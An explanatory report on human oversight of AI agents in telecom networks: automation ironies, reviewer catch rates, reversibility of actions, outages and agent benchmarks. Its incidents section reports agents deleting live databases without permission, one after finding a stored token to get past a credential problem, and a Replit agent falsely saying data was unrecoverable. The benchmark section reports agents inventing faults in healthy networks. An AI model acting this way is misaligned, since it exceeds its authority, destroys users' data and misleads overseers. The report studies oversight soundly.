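Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against relying on a human supervisor in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She started by observing that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then mostly monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

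Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, but after a long period of monitoring may overshoot back and forth like a novice. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

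An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who suddenly has to take over can't prepare this way. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be neither.

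Bainbridge considered it humanly impossible to monitor a system for rare faults. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

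Bainbridge's last step is that operators can't properly check a computer's decisions. The computer can decide faster than a person and consider more factors, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

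This last step is too strong for many network faults, because a diagnosis can be much easier to check than to find. If an engineer is told that a cell is slow because its antenna points too far down, they can compare the antenna's angle with its height and the distance to the customer in a minute or two. Software can also measure whether the repair worked. The argument is more convincing for continuous optimisation, where an agent may adjust hundreds of settings at once and no single change looks wrong.

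Skill loss is probably not yet a serious problem in most operations centres. Bainbridge wrote that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience, and network engineers get many alarms. Skill loss will become a serious problem if automation succeeds. At Level 4, as the NGMN Alliance describes it, people handle only the exceptions, so agents take over the routine faults on which junior engineers learn. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training, which would be a reason not to cut training budgets as agents improve.

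### Experiments on taking over from automation

Endsley had co-authored a study of this problem in 1995. The experimenters automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge as rules, and observed how people coped when it failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The more of the task the program had done, the worse people's awareness and performance after the failure tended to be. The experimenters attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. A person reading an agent's recommendation also receives information passively.

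In Kaber and Endsley's own experiment, thirty university students did a simple computer task in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. There were ten levels of help, from none to full automation. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked the student what was going on.

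The students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer only carried them out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to devise the plans, perhaps because considering its suggestions took time. Whether the person or the computer made the final selection had no significant effect. The students let the most boxes through when they had no help at all, so the results don't support fully manual work. They suggest that automating execution is a more reliable way to improve performance than having the computer help with planning, though eliminating boxes is very different from diagnosing problems in a mobile core.

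Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a general pattern in which more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

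Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much was automated and by how well people did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau). A value of +1 means that a measure always rises with automation, −1 that it always falls, and 0 that there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
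|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These numbers measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not by how much, so an operator can't convert −0.34 into extra minutes of outage.

The trade-off looked much worse in the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure has very little support. TM Forum's table also separates analysis from decision, so the result would be a strong reason to keep engineers involved in decisions if more experiments confirmed it.

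The meta-analysis is also better evidence about supervisors than about approvers. It defined failure as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. An agent that gives a wrong diagnosis hasn't visibly broken down, so the approver's difficulty is realising that anything is wrong. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. Of the 11 experiments, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

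The meta-analysis found no medium level of automation that avoided the trade-off. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk as well as some benefit. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that many researchers had hoped automating only part of the work would bring many of the benefits while keeping people involved enough to retain their awareness and skills.

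### Whether trained staff do better

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. With more automation, performance in normal operation rose in one of the four, fell in another and didn't change in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a failure, and it found no effect.

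Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with differing amounts of automation. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and the experiment showed no drop in how well they handled failures.

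Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures never did. The awareness measure covered which readings were important, but not their current values. There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the study didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings of whether they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

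For a network operator, the objection about the valve matters most. The telecom equivalent of the experiment is a base station that fails while the agent works correctly. The result is encouraging for that case, because the crews seemed able to follow events with a lot of automation. But it is little evidence of whether people would notice an agent misdiagnosing the fault, which is what approval is supposed to catch. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some of the laboratory findings with expert participants in a complex simulation that used three realistic levels of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the findings apply in real workplaces.

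### What carries over to a network operations centre

None of these experiments tested NOC staff or agents built on language models, so they can't show whether engineers catch nine in ten of an agent's mistakes or only one in ten. An operator that needs to know the catch rate will have to measure it.

The finding that people lose track of work they no longer do is the most likely to apply to telecom networks. It appeared in several different tasks, and nothing about running a network suggests that engineers would be an exception. The half-hour limit on attention probably matters less, because a NOC engineer is more likely to have too many alarms than too few. It could matter more in the "dark" operations centres some vendors envisage, where one person might watch a quiet screen all night.

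Language models probably make the approver's task harder than it was in the older experiments. A crash makes an expert system's failure obvious, but an agent can fluently explain a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and current agents often don't. But a suspicious engineer can usually find evidence to test the agent's explanation in the network's records of alarms, settings and recent changes.

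The handover from agent to engineer is a particular weakness because, as the NGMN Alliance points out, the standards give little guidance on it. The Alliance's own document is more specific about handovers between agents, which should include the context of the task, the services affected, the evidence, and the conclusions with their levels of confidence and risk. Engineers need at least the same information. They also need a list of what the agent has already changed, because otherwise they may mistake the effects of a failed repair for symptoms of the original fault.

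Even a good handover takes time to absorb. If plant operators needed 15 minutes or more to get a feel for a process they knew well, an engineer given two minutes to take over a fault across the radio and core networks will mostly be guessing. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised having a reliable automatic response, or not building the process at all if a failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, she thought operators could gain time with a few responses they had practised until they could do them without thinking. In a network, one such response might be to freeze all further changes while the engineer works out what has happened.

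### Showing the evidence and asking for a diagnosis first

Operators can make the automation's activity visible to the engineer. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped with automation that controls individual components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to what an AI agent does. A dashboard that displays an agent's steps may still be useful for investigating what went wrong, but it may not help engineers catch mistakes in time.

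In a stronger version, the agent shows the engineer the evidence but not its recommendation. For the failed base station, the engineer would see the time of the update, the memory readings and the power log, but not the recommendation to "roll back". The engineer then has to choose the action, and the meta-analysis suggests that human involvement matters most at this step. The evidence for this method is indirect, and using it sacrifices much of the agent's speed. It makes most sense for rare, consequential decisions, such as restarting a core network function that serves a million customers.

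TeckNexus recommends something similar for a sample of ordinary faults. Engineers diagnose them without seeing the agent's proposal, and the operator compares the answers. This prevents the engineers from anchoring on the agent's diagnosis and gives them practice. None of the experiments above tested this method on network faults. When the two diagnoses differ, either could be wrong, so the operator has to wait and see which one the repair confirms.

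Requiring engineers to make an independent diagnosis every time would be a mistake, because doing the whole diagnosis and then reviewing the agent's version would take longer than working without the agent. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

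TeckNexus also suggests tracking approval rates and approval times, and treating a rate that climbs towards 100 per cent as a warning. Approval times are informative because nobody can check a power log in three seconds. Approval rates are much less informative when the agent is good. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong and engineers never reject a correct one. The approval rate would range only from 98 per cent, if they caught every error, to 100 per cent, if they caught none.

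| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 98% |
| Catches half | 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |

The results of a perfect reviewer and a useless one differ by only two percentage points, so a small change in the agent's accuracy could hide the difference.

Seeded errors directly measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. The operator puts proposals it knows to be wrong into the queue, blocks them from reaching the network, and counts how many the engineers reject. The test needs a fair number of these proposals, because an engineer who catches 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. Pooling a whole team's results gives a more useful figure sooner and feels less like a trap for individuals. The seeded errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured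 rate will be too high.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry the same risk if they are frequent or secret. Telling engineers that the queue contains occasional tests, and revealing each one straight after the decision, should limit the loss of trust. Engineers could instead experience the agent's failures in training, where they would not mistake them for its normal performance. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so they don't show how much it would reduce the harm from a real failure.

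### Fewer reviews and more practice

Reducing the number of reviews gives engineers time to do each one properly, as the earlier queue example showed. The hard part is choosing which cases to review. TeckNexus suggests sending an agent's low-confidence proposals for active investigation, but acknowledges that this works only if the confidence signal is genuine. If an agent's confidence scores are just as high when it is wrong, its errors will pass without review. An operator can check this by comparing past scores with how the repairs turned out. Until the operator has done so, it is safer to select cases by how much harm a mistake could do, and to add a random sample of the rest.

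Engineers who do fewer reviews also have less contact with the network, so their knowledge may decline faster. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. For example, an engineer who sees only the 10 strangest faults each week has little sense of what a normal fault looks like.

She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't practical, training them on a simulator. In a NOC, engineers could handle a share of routine faults themselves, with the agent switched off for those cases. This makes repairs somewhat slower for faults that the agent would probably have fixed correctly. The argument for practice is strong because skills decline without it, but none of the studies above shows how many faults an engineer needs to handle each month to stay competent.

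Engineers can use simulators to practise for rare events without putting customers at risk. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a system generally behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Engineers who must recognise a fault from how it develops need to practise on a simulation that changes over time rather than on still pictures of a control panel. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

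## Which network actions can be undone

An engineer who has approved a wrong change can often put the old setting back, yet customers may still be without service for hours. In February 2024, staff at the American operator AT&T Mobility reversed a faulty change in about two hours, but full service took at least 12 to return, as the communications regulator found in the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). Whether an operator can undo an action depends on four questions:

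- Can it restore the old state? A setting has a previous value, but a deleted record is gone unless somebody kept a copy.
- How long does that take? A command may take seconds, while a visit to the site can take hours.
- Can anyone still reach the equipment? A change that cuts off a router may also cut off the command that would repair it.
- What harm remains afterwards? A repaired network doesn't complete the calls that failed in the meantime.

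Restoring the old state is also only one stage of an outage, whose length is roughly:

outage = time to notice + time to find the cause + time to reach the equipment + time to restore it + time for customers to reconnect

An action that takes minutes to undo can therefore still cause a 14-hour outage if nobody notices the problem.

### Four outages and what delayed recovery

The outages below began with changes that people made using conventional tools and automation. They show how much damage a wrong action can do, but not how often an AI agent would take one.

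| Outage | Trigger | Who was affected | Duration | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command | Users worldwide | 6 to 7 hours | Reaching the equipment |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Deletion of a routing filter | More than 12 million customers | About 26 hours | Finding the cause |
| AT&T, February 2024 | Misconfigured new equipment | More than 125 million devices | At least 12 hours | Reconnecting phones |
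| Optus, September 2025 | Isolating a gateway without diverting its traffic | Emergency callers in several Australian states and territories | About 14 hours | Noticing the failure |

Facebook's outage started during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug kept an audit tool from blocking the command. The company's domain-name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, could no longer reach the data centres. Communications of the ACM describes how the servers then withdrew the routes that led to them, so the rest of the internet couldn't find the servers even though they still worked.

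The internal tools engineers would normally have used for the repair ran over the same network. Engineers had to enter a data centre to reverse the change, according to Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021*. This secondary account puts the outage at roughly six hours, while the monitoring company ThousandEyes counted more than seven. Facebook hasn't published the exact command or the bug, so outsiders can't tell whether a human reviewer would have spotted the danger.

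The Canadian operator Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. At 4.43 am, staff tidying up router settings deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. The core routers had no overload limit and began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and home services stopped across the country because both used the same core. This account comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator.

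Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, so staff could skip laboratory testing and the higher levels of approval. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms for changes to such a filter. The earlier successes were also poor evidence that the sixth phase was low risk, since the filter had been in place during all of them. Similarly, an AI agent's long record of safe antenna adjustments would be weak evidence that it can safely change routing.

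Engineers reached Rogers' routers through a management network that depended on the core, and their phones ran on Rogers' own service. The company had to send people to remote sites, along with SIM cards from other operators so that they could talk to each other. Staff initially couldn't access the failed routers' error logs and had completed several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to roll back. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Restoring service took roughly another 12, partly because Rogers had to limit how fast phones reconnected.

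Many Rogers customers couldn't reach emergency services either. The base stations were still on while the core was down, so phones did not automatically switch to another operator's network. A partial outage can therefore be worse for emergency callers than a complete one.

At 2.42 a.m., an AT&T employee put a misconfigured piece of equipment into the live network without the peer review that company procedures required. Three minutes later, the network automatically disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading. This "protect mode" worked as designed, but AT&T had not prepared the network to leave it. Once engineers had removed the equipment, all the phones tried to register again at the same time and overloaded the registration systems. Clearing the congestion took more than ten hours. The outage blocked over 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency centres.

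In September 2025, the Australian operator Optus made a network change that it could undo almost instantly. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, its contractor Nokia isolated a gateway before a firewall upgrade without first diverting the traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but 455 of 605 emergency calls failed, according to AAP. At 2.20 that afternoon, Optus told Nokia to reopen the gateway, and emergency calls worked again within minutes. These times come from an account of Kerry Schott's independent review in the trade publication CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

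Optus and Nokia didn't know anything serious was wrong until the early afternoon. An alert went off minutes after the work began, but Nokia attributed it to the planned change. Another followed about half an hour later, and nobody properly investigated either one. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Five customers rang to report the problem, but the call centre didn't escalate any of their reports.

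Human approval had already failed by then. Nokia rated the work as having "no impact", and three reviewers passed a procedure that lacked a step for diverting traffic. An engineer had decided to isolate the gateway as a precaution, although six earlier upgrades of the same kind had not involved isolation. Schott blamed a lack of care and of discipline in following procedures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineer who did the work followed the procedure correctly, and that others had selected and reviewed it. The objection is persuasive about that engineer. It also matters for automation, because software would have carried out the same faulty procedure.

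A rollback could not undo the failed calls. RNZ links two of them to deaths, and the regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court.

### Rollback and changes that undo themselves

A configuration rollback needs a saved copy of the earlier settings. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), the US FCC's guidance after the AT&T outage, recommends testing the network after each change and having a documented back-out plan for maintenance. The FCC noted that the industry had recommended these practices for almost a decade or more.

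Rollback works well when one recent change has caused an obvious fault on one device. It becomes harder as changes accumulate. If engineers restore Monday's configuration on Thursday, they also remove whatever colleagues added on Tuesday and Wednesday. They also have to know which change to reverse, and Rogers' staff did not. AI agents could make this much worse. If an operator's software takes 240 actions an hour, as in the earlier staffing example, a fault that someone notices after half an hour would have 120 possible causes. Xona Partners recommends limiting the number of changes in one maintenance window. An agent's log should also link every change to the devices it affected, so that engineers can quickly rule out most changes.

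Software can automatically roll back a change when a performance figure gets worse, but only if it monitors the right figure. Optus's chief executive initially said that the company's telemetry showed nothing abnormal after the firewall upgrade, though it didn't specifically monitor the carriage of emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The later review found that checks after the upgrade did show call failures rising, but staff missed the increase. An automatic rollback tied to the rate of failed emergency calls in each state would probably have ended the outage much sooner.

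A router can also undo a change when it hears nothing further. NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment, has an optional feature called confirmed commit. The internet standard RFC 6241 (2011) defines how it works:

1. An engineer or a program sends the new settings as a confirmed commit, which starts a timer. The default is ten minutes.
2. The router applies the settings immediately.
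3. The sender checks that everything works and sends a confirmation.
4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the router restores its earlier settings.

The router also restores them if the connection to the sender drops first, unless the sender has asked for the change to survive a lost connection. So if an engineer accidentally locks themselves out, the router can undo the change without needing a command from outside.

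Confirmed commit lets a change take effect without prior approval, but the network reverses it unless someone confirms it afterwards. This differs from both approval and supervision as operators usually practise them. If the engineer is too busy to respond, the network returns to a state that worked, whereas an ordinary veto period would let the change stand. However, the network also reverses good changes that nobody confirms.

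The feature might have helped Rogers a lot. Its core routers were failing within two minutes, so staff would have had no reason to confirm the change, and the feature would have restored the filter after ten minutes. Crashed routers might still have needed attention, but finding the cause would not have taken 14 hours. At AT&T, an automatic reversal could have shortened the two-hour rollback, but not the congestion that followed. It would probably not have helped Optus, because ordinary calls still worked, so an engineer who checked them would have confirmed the change.

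Two further weaknesses matter for AI agents. If the agent that made a change also confirms it, the protection is only as good as the agent's own test. The confirmation should come from a separate program that measures the service, or from a person when the stakes are high. RFC 6241 warns that reverting can erase changes made in the meantime through other connections, unless the sender has locked the configuration. If several agents work on the same router, one agent's change could time out and revert, undoing another agent's repair.

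### Testing on a few sites or on a model

An operator can limit the damage by making a change at a few sites first and continuing only if those sites stay healthy. Software companies call this a canary release, and they have growing reason to use it. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data from 22,000 developers showing that the number of code changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3 per cent. In a separate survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94 per cent rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents traceable to it. Neither dataset follows individual changes from review to failure, so they can't show that poor review caused the incidents. They do suggest that code can look good to a reviewer and still be unsafe.

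How much a trial reveals depends on its size. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of sites, the chance that a random trial of *n* sites includes at least one of them is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose new software fails only on an old type of radio unit, found at one base station in a hundred. A trial at 20 randomly chosen stations has an 18 per cent chance of including one, a trial at 100 has a 63 per cent chance, and a trial at about 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Choosing stations to cover every type of equipment is far more efficient than adding random ones. The trial must also last long enough, since a program that slowly uses up its memory may run well for a week before it hangs.

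A more basic limitation of staged rollout is that a change at one site may affect others. AT&T's service failed nationwide three minutes after the company added a single piece of equipment. Routers are designed to share routing information, so a few routers at Rogers could overload the core. Trying a change at one site first is safe only if something prevents errors from spreading, such as the overload limit that Rogers' core routers lacked.

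Earlier successes are also useful evidence only if the later changes follow the same steps. Optus had completed 15 of 18 firewall upgrades when the sixteenth went wrong because engineers isolated the gateway, which they had not done in the earlier upgrades.

A digital twin lets the operator try a change without touching any live site. Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom used one, with several AI agents, to recreate a past Swisscom outage. The test flagged the misconfiguration that had caused the outage, and after they corrected the change, all tests passed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, described by a company with an interest in the technology. The testers also knew there was a fault to find. A better test would mix harmful changes with harmless ones and count missed faults and false alarms.

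The NGMN Alliance lists validation on digital twins among what operators need before using AI agents at commercial scale. A realistic enough twin is hard to build. AT&T's laboratory tests did not reveal the misconfiguration or its effects. To predict how long that outage would last, a twin would also have had to simulate tens of millions of phones reconnecting at once.

The Optus failure would have been harder still to predict, because it depended on how individual phones behaved. To fix a problem with one model of Google phone, Optus had cut the time a phone spent trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10. In laboratory tests, Apple and Samsung phones then reacted differently when the gateway didn't answer, and some took 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network. A twin that included only Optus's own equipment would have missed this. It might also have repeated mistakes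 in company records, which listed the firewall as low risk.

### A separate route to the equipment

Rollback is of little use if the command can't reach the device. Operators can avoid this with a management network that is physically separate from the one carrying customers' traffic. Rogers built one after its outage and gave its operations centre backup connections from other companies. Xona Partners recommends that all operators do the same and give critical staff SIM cards from rival networks.

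A separate network can still share a weak point with the main one, such as a fibre route, a power supply or the system that checks engineers' passwords. The only convincing test is to disconnect a site from the main network and see whether staff can still log in. The separate network also needs strong security, because it gives an intruder direct access to the most important equipment.

AI agents need this route as much as engineers do. An agent can't repair a failed core network if it runs in a data centre that is reachable only through that core. An agent that depends on a language model in an outside company's cloud has a similar problem when the operator's internet connection fails. In the worst outages, people may therefore have to work without the agent, and possibly without the tools it normally uses.

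### How reversible common actions are

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each action works and on the outages above, assuming the operator has saved the old settings.

| Action | How to undo it | Harm that may remain | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a cell | Restore the old angle or power, usually in seconds or minutes | Dropped calls and slow data nearby | High |
| Putting cells to sleep | Wake them, usually within minutes | Failed calls where no other cell provides coverage | High if coverage overlaps |
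| Rerouting traffic | Restore the old route, often in seconds | Congestion or lost calls in the meantime | High if management access uses another path |
| Restarting a function | Impossible to undo; wait for it to start again | Lost sessions and a rush of reconnections | Medium; low for a large core function |
| Upgrading software | Load the old version, in minutes to hours per site | Downtime; changes to data that the old version can't read | Medium |
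| Changing core routing policy | Restore the old policy, if the router is reachable | Widespread outage and failed emergency calls | Low |
| Deleting subscriber data | Restore a backup, if one exists | Loss of everything recorded since the backup | None without a backup |

Tuning a cell is the easiest action to reverse because the setting is a number and the effects stay close to the site. But one agent may change hundreds of cells in an hour, and neighbouring cells then adjust to the new settings. After that, restoring a single cell may make service in the area worse, so the operator needs to save the settings of the whole group and restore them together.

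Putting a cell to sleep at the wrong time can cause more serious harm than tuning it badly. If it is the only cell covering a rural valley, waking it after five minutes does not help somebody who needed to call an ambulance during that time. The same command can be safe in a city if another cell covers the same area, because customers may notice only slower data.

Rerouting is normally easy to reverse, and networks routinely do it automatically. It is dangerous when an operator does only half of it, as Optus did when it closed one path without moving the emergency calls to another.

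A restart can't be undone by restoring a previous value. The function usually returns with the same settings, but it may lose what was in its memory, such as which phones were connected. For one base station, this is a minor nuisance. When a core function that serves millions of people restarts, their phones may all try to reconnect at once, as happened at AT&T. Restarting identical copies one at a time is much safer, provided the others have enough capacity to take over.

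Software upgrades are harder to reverse than they look. Even the automatic rollback in 3GPP's Level 1 works only if the old version is still compatible with the systems around it. If the upgrade has converted a database to a new format, the old software may not be able to read it. Rolling back may also restore the security flaw that the upgrade was meant to fix.

Postponing an upgrade can also be risky. In 2026 the Australian operator Telstra had a nationwide mobile outage that it could have prevented by heeding a supplier's warning to upgrade the software on one piece of equipment, according to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T*. An operator that requires approval for every upgrade and leaves requests waiting for weeks may avoid outages caused by faulty upgrades but have others caused by outdated software.

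Changes to core routing policy rank low for reversibility, even though an engineer can restore a deleted filter by typing a few lines. A change affects the whole network within minutes and can lock out the engineers who would need to reverse it. A confirmed commit and a separate management network would justify a higher rating, but calls that fail before the old policy is restored would still be lost.

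Deleting subscriber data is the clearest case of an irreversible action. Suppose an operator backs up its subscriber database every midnight and an agent deletes the database at six in the evening. Restoring the backup would not recover the new contracts and changed numbers from the 18 hours since midnight. The database also contains a secret key for each SIM card, which the network uses to check that a phone is genuine. If the operator loses every copy of those keys, customers need new SIM cards.

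Operators can make deletion more reversible by having the system hide a deleted record and erase it only after 30 days. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a related approach at a cleaning company whose AI agent could have overwritten good records. A consultant, CJ Combs, added a buffer that holds new records temporarily. For personal data, the waiting period must also comply with any legal duty to erase the data.

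The same article quotes Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells software for reversing agents' actions by restoring snapshots. He warned that actions outside a company's own systems, such as bank transfers, are harder to undo. A telecom operator takes many such actions. If it texts the wrong information to a million customers, it can send a correction but can't unsend the original message. It can withdraw a faulty route it has announced to other networks, but those networks must then process the withdrawal.

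### Outages attributed to AI agents

The reported cases from 2025 and 2026 described here come from cloud and software companies, not telecom operators. This is only weak evidence that telecom agents are safer, because people still carry out the agent's recommendations in most of the deployments TeckNexus studied.

The most prominent case is disputed. In December 2025, a system used by Amazon's cloud customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon called the event brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured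 access controls", rather than AI.

The two accounts are compatible, because faulty access controls would explain how the agent was able to delete a live system but not why it did. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents had cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of later incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

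The facts are less disputed in the case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The company's systems were down for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. The agent had run into a problem with a password or similar credential during a routine task. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that it then found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to run the deletion. PocketOS restored an older partial backup, which left large gaps in its records.

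A similar accident ended better in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. The agent told the customer that the data was unrecoverable, but Replit restored it from a saved checkpoint. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to judge whether an action is reversible. They need to check beforehand by restoring a real backup, and to store that backup where the agent's credentials don't work.

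## How reliable AI agents are at running networks

Operators that let AI agents change their networks report how fast the agents work, but rarely how often the agents make mistakes. When TM Forum (2026) and IBM surveyed 130 operators, 72 per cent believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence that it was. Most evidence on error rates comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that agents perform on simulated networks. In the 2026 benchmarks, agents diagnosed clearly described faults well, but also reported faults in healthy networks and left many repairs unfinished.

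### Diagnosing faults from a ticket

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 200 trouble tickets about eight small networks, each with 4 to 32 virtual devices running real routing software. In 80 cases, the network had a fault and the ticket described it accurately. In 48, the ticket named the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken.

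Two of the agents, Claude Code and SADE, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code is a general coding agent, while SADE adds troubleshooting playbooks. The third, ReAct, was a simple loop of reasoning and tool use running on GPT-5. All three had the same 22 diagnostic tools and a limit of 20 turns. Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the known truth, with 70 per cent of the weight on the correct diagnosis and 30 per cent on the explanation.

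With accurate tickets, the agents scored between 0.91 and 0.94. Tickets that blamed the wrong device or cause made little difference, because a real fault leaves evidence that an agent can find. The agents did worse when nothing was wrong. They usually confirmed that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless to blame. The table shows how often they reported a fault in a healthy network, as a share of the runs where they gave an answer.

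| Style of the mistaken ticket | SADE (Sonnet 4.6) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | ReAct (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, vague | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Non-technical, unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

Vague tickets are harder for the agent to refute than confident but mistaken ones, because they contain no definite claim it can test. Operators could probably prevent some false alarms by adding a field for an address or device name to their ticket forms. If 30 of every 100 tickets concerned healthy networks, the rates in the first row would mean between three and seven invented faults per 100 tickets.

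SADE raised more false alarms on the technical tickets than Claude Code did with the same model. Its playbooks seem to have given it more possible faults to blame. Yet the judge rated SADE's reasoning on those tickets as the best supported of the three. This is a problem for human approval, because an engineer may confirm that the evidence is real and still approve an unnecessary repair.

Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves, so real tickets may produce different rates. They also found that for 8 per cent of the combinations of agent and ticket, the score changed by at least half a point between runs, so an agent that diagnoses a fault correctly once may fail on the same fault another time.

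### Writing configurations

Routers accept many commands that do the wrong thing, so a configuration test has to check how the network behaves afterwards. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for 480 tasks, such as making traffic to one destination take a particular path. The AI agents had 20 turns to configure several emulated routers at once, using the vendor's own commands, and hidden tests then checked the result.

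The best agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning switched off. It passed an average of 96.1 per cent of the tests in each task, but passed every test in only 85.2 per cent of tasks. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator because a routing change that is mostly correct can still cut off a site. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for an operator to run on its own computers, completed fewer than one task in ten.

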